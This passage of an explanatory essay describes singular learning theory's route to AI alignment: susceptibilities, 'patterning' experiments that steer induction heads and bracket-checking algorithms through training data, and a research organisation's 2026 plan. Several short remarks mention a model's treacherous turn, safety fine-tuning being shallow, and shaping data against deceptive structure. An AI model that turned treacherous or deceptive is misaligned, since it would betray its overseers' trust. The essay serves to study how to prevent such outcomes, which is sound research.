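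Vaintrob doubts the link even for Bayesian learners, because real networks have limited data and very many parameters (*Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*). Murfet has been optimistic about turning SLT into a theory of deep learning, but has said that it isn't one yet and may face fundamental obstacles.

### From internal structure to new situations

A model's computation determines its output on every input, so in a sense the last link can't fail. The substantial claim is that researchers can find a manageable description of that computation and use it to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

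This may not be possible in neural networks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expected many learned algorithms to be untidy collections of partial programs and rules of thumb. Understanding one circuit would then reveal little about how the model behaves in a new situation, because a different part might take over. They said the connection between internal structure and generalisation still needed a mathematical account. Skalse's objection about low learning coefficients also applies here.

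The paper also notes that a little further training can undo safety fine-tuning, and takes this as evidence that present methods produce only shallow changes. If so, a model in a new situation might keep its abilities but lose its good behaviour. But a model that is easy to retrain could still behave well on every new input until somebody deliberately changed its parameters.

### Does alignment need a theory at all?

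Someone could accept every step of this argument and still reject its conclusion, because machine learning has advanced with almost no theory of how structure determines generalisation, and alignment by trial and error has worked surprisingly well so far. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues replied with a comparison to steam engines. Engineers built the early engines by tinkering, but accidents multiplied as pressures and temperatures rose, and safe operation came to depend on thermodynamics. Hoogland used the same comparison in a September 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*.

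The comparison gives a reason to want some theory, but not to think SLT is the right one. According to the paper, the accidents also led the British and French governments to investigate, so theory wasn't the only response.

Others think that a theory good enough for safety is out of reach, and would focus instead on policy and safeguards around deployed models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answered that interpretability had already progressed further than one would expect if the extreme version of this view were true. They cited sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features and have found many interpretable ones in large language models. They conceded that the understanding needed for safety might still be unattainable.

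### Running the chain backwards

Five months later, Hoogland (2025) stated the position more bluntly in *SLT for AI Safety*: developers use essentially the same methods to align models as to make them more capable, and the main difference is the data. On this view, alignment is therefore a kind of data engineering, and the question is which data to use.

To answer this question, researchers would have to work backwards from the algorithm they want to the data that would produce it. *SLT for AI Safety* names two hypotheses that would make this possible. The first, Structural Bayesianism, is that the loss landscape around a network's parameters reflects the network's algorithms, so researchers with the right tools could infer them from the landscape. The second, the S4 correspondence, would let researchers turn a requirement on the algorithms into a change in the data.

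Hoogland still listed the treacherous turn as a danger, but as one of several ways training might go wrong. A model might also learn a dangerous simplification of what developers asked for, or behave differently when circumstances change. Hoogland said that success would not guarantee safety and would leave other areas of safety research with more risk to manage. One possible reason is that the theory could make models more capable. Murfet has suggested that a better understanding of scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, could help developers improve on them.

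The change of emphasis soon appeared in job advertisements. When Timaeus advertised for a research engineer to start in late 2025, it described the work as applying SLT to alignment, "including developmental interpretability".

### How to measure a response

To run the chain backwards, researchers need to know how each part of a network would respond to a change in the data. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced susceptibilities to measure this. The term comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is how strongly it becomes magnetised in a weak magnetic field. Here the material is a network, and the field is a slight shift in its training data, for example towards legal text or code from GitHub.

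Take one attention head and hold the rest of the network fixed. Sample settings of the head's parameters near the trained ones, as in LLC estimation. For each sample, record the overall loss, L, and the loss on one particular token, ℓ. The head's susceptibility to that token is

χ = −Cov(L − L*, ℓ − L)

where L* is the overall loss at the checkpoint. The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

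Suppose four samples raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 nats, and the loss on the token exceeds the overall loss by 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. The covariance is 0.0025, so the susceptibility is −0.0025. The changes to the head that do the most damage overall also do the most damage to this prediction, which suggests that the head helps make it. If the last four numbers were in reverse order, the susceptibility would be +0.0025, and the head would seem to work against the prediction.

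This covariance also predicts a response to new data. If 1% of the weight in the data shifts to this token, settings of the head that spoil the prediction become less probable. Those settings also raise the overall loss most, so the average rise in overall loss among the samples should shrink. The predicted change is nβ × χ × 0.01. If nβ is 30, this is −0.00075, which lowers the average from 0.025 to 0.02425. The calculation doesn't require retraining the network, because all the samples come from the original data. For a shift towards a whole dataset, such as GitHub code, the calculation uses the average susceptibility of its tokens.

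The LLC gives one number for a network or a component. Susceptibilities give a number for each pair of component and token, so they can show which data a component responds to. They also need only one checkpoint, so they can be used to interpret a network even without its developmental history.

### What the responses reveal

Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities in the three-million-parameter language model, using 20,000 tokens from each dataset. They then looked for the main patterns of variation in each of the model's two layers. The largest accounted for 95.34% of the variation in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. In this pattern, all the heads responded alike, and the tokens differed mainly by whether they started or ended a word.

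The second pattern accounted for only 1.83% and 0.39%. But it separated the five heads of the induction circuit, which tended to promote the continuation of repeated sequences, from the other eleven, which tended to suppress it. The same split appeared in all four models the team trained from different random seeds.

The agreement across models makes it unlikely that such a small pattern is noise. However, the team already knew from earlier experiments which heads belonged to the circuit. The third pattern was harder to interpret because the match was less exact. It seemed to concern closing brackets, and three of the five heads on one side were already known to help match brackets, but the role of another was unclear. Baker and colleagues also warned that nobody understands well how the sampler's settings affect the estimates.

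In the embryology study, Wang and colleagues followed these responses through training. As the induction circuit formed, their picture of the model widened along the second pattern. Wang and Murfet (2026) later calculated in *Patterning* that this pattern made up 2.24% of the variation across all 16 heads in the finished model. They then targeted it in their first attempt to control what a network develops.

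### From reading structure to producing it

Patterning means choosing training data so as to produce a desired internal structure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had already proposed it under that name, as the counterpart of interpretability. Wang and Murfet supplied a method. If h is a list of the weights on different parts of the data, and μ a list of measurements of the network's components, then for small changes

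dμ = χ dh

where χ is a table of susceptibilities with a row for each component and a column for each token. This equation predicts how a change in the data affects the components. For patterning, one chooses the effect and solves for the data:

dh = χ† dμ

The symbol † marks the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired effect. For example, suppose one component has susceptibilities of −0.3 and 0.4 to two tokens, and we want to raise its measurement by 0.05. The smallest change that achieves this is to lower the first token's weight by 0.06 and raise the second's by 0.08, since (−0.3)(−0.06) + (0.4)(0.08) = 0.05.

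Some targets cannot be reached by any available change in the data. Others require large changes because the components respond weakly. The equation is unreliable for large changes, since it is exact only for infinitely small ones.

To control the induction circuit, Wang and Murfet scored each training token by its place in the second pattern. They gave the tokens most typical of repeated sequences a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss, and trained four models with each weighting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner than with the normal weight of 1. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. The second pattern made up 2.96% of the variation in one model with the normal weight and 0.98% in one with a weight of 0. Wang and Murfet don't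 give this figure for the other models of either kind.

As a side effect, models with suppressed induction heads responded differently to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. All three altered weightings also gave a higher loss on the original text.

Unsurprisingly, a model doesn't learn to continue repeated sequences when training gives it no credit for doing so. A simple rule for spotting repeats might have worked as well as susceptibilities. Indeed, Wang and Murfet changed two other structures by editing the text by hand. When they replaced long runs of spaces with single spaces, the "fin" of spaces in the embryology picture lost its shape. When they inserted long runs of closing curly brackets, a new fin grew. These experiments confirm that data shape a model's structure, but they don't show that researchers need the equation to find the right data.

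### Choosing between two algorithms

A harder test used a task that Saphra and others had studied in 2025, in which small transformers decide whether sequences of brackets are correctly nested. The sequence "(())" is correct, while "())(" is not, although it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training data left out all sequences like "())(", so a network could classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. The omitted sequences then served as a test, since a network that checks nesting should reject them and one that counts should accept them.

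Both algorithms can fit the training data perfectly, so the free energy formula favours whichever has the lower learning coefficient. To discourage one algorithm, Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise its coefficient more than the other's. They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 examples in networks that had learned one algorithm or the other. Most of the examples that discouraged nesting most strongly were correct sequences with two extra closing brackets, such as "(())))". They wrote a program to generate many more of these, and did the same for a type of sequence meant to discourage counting.

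They trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Extra examples meant to discourage nesting | 0.004 |
| Extra examples meant to discourage counting | 0.497 |

All 100 networks learned to count when trained with the examples meant to discourage nesting. The other intervention worked less well, and the average network still failed about half the test. Both algorithms give the same answer to every training example, so neither dataset directly distinguished them.

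This is better evidence for the method than the induction experiment, because the rankings revealed a useful type of example that few people would have thought of. In hindsight, it might work because a sequence such as "(())))" goes wrong only at the end, where counting also catches the mistake.

Measurements of the learning coefficient support the theory for only one of the interventions. As Wang and Murfet had predicted, the examples meant to discourage nesting raised the coefficient of networks that checked nesting and left the others almost unchanged. The examples meant to discourage counting were supposed to raise the coefficient of networks that counted, but they lowered it for both kinds of network, and more for those that checked nesting. The result was still in the intended direction, though not through the intended mechanism. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes may have been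 too large for the equation to apply. Even the first intervention replaced 36,600 of the 200,000 training examples, or about 18%.

### What stands between patterning and safety

The method requires a lot of compute. Wang and Murfet measured this in forward passes, each of which runs the model once on one sample of data. Training the small language model took about 15 million, while collecting the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many. They expect the ratio to fall for larger models, because the compute needed for training grows faster with model size than the compute needed to measure one checkpoint. They also suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities, and intervening only at critical moments in training, which would again make use of the programme's work on how models develop.

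Wang and Murfet described the uses of patterning in alignment as future possibilities. One idea is to find data that make an unwanted solution more complex, so that training is less likely to settle on it. Another is to require that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data. Deleting suspicious examples might not achieve this, because a pattern can be spread across many examples that look harmless individually.

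In the bracket experiment, however, the researchers knew both algorithms and already had networks that used each one. To discourage deception in the same way, they would need a deceptive model or another way to recognise the structure to avoid. They would also have to show that changing the measured quantities changes behaviour that matters for safety, which Wang and Murfet left to future work.

### SLT's place in the 2026 plan

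The patterning equation takes the desired structure as given, and the plan that Resolution published in June 2026 also leaves the choice of target to something other than SLT. The founders write that SLT might provide the "knobs" for influencing a model but can't determine how to set them, so they look to scalable oversight for the settings. Oversight in turn depends on learning theory. For example, one oversight method has AI systems debate each other, and even if the ideal outcome of a debate is safe, the method is useless if training can't reach that outcome.

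Resolution aims for "higher confidence", before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that the system will be aligned. Its founders want principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in situations people control will carry over to situations they don't. This makes generalisation central, as Kosoy had recommended in 2023. The founders don't expect a complete theory of deep learning, but they think a better theory could soon improve how developers train models after the initial phase on general text.

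The founders described Timaeus's contribution as applying SLT to alignment and did not use the term "developmental interpretability". Their hope of learning which periods of training matter most still reflects that idea.

### Faster AI progress

By its own account, the programme turned towards training data because alignment methods already work through data, not in response to faster AI progress. But in its review of 2024, Timaeus linked other changes to the pace of AI. It said it had diversified its research so that some of it would be useful even if advanced AI arrived soon, and that faster progress made its mission more urgent. It also expected AI to speed up its own theory and experiments during 2025. Because small reasoning models had improved so much, it thought tools able to handle tens or hundreds of billions of parameters would be enough to study leading models.

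In 2026 the pace of progress became a main reason for reorganising. Resolution's founders thought that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, and that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how the leading companies train their models. Separate groups exchanging ideas every six months would do so only about six times in three years, so the founders wanted people from different fields in one organisation.

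The founders also planned to automate much of the research. Coding agents had improved enough since late 2025 to run experiments, and AI had recently settled a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. The founders were not confident that automation would work in time. Models still lacked the judgement to decide which theorems were worth proving, so the founders expected people and AI systems to work together at first, much as programmers already worked with AI.
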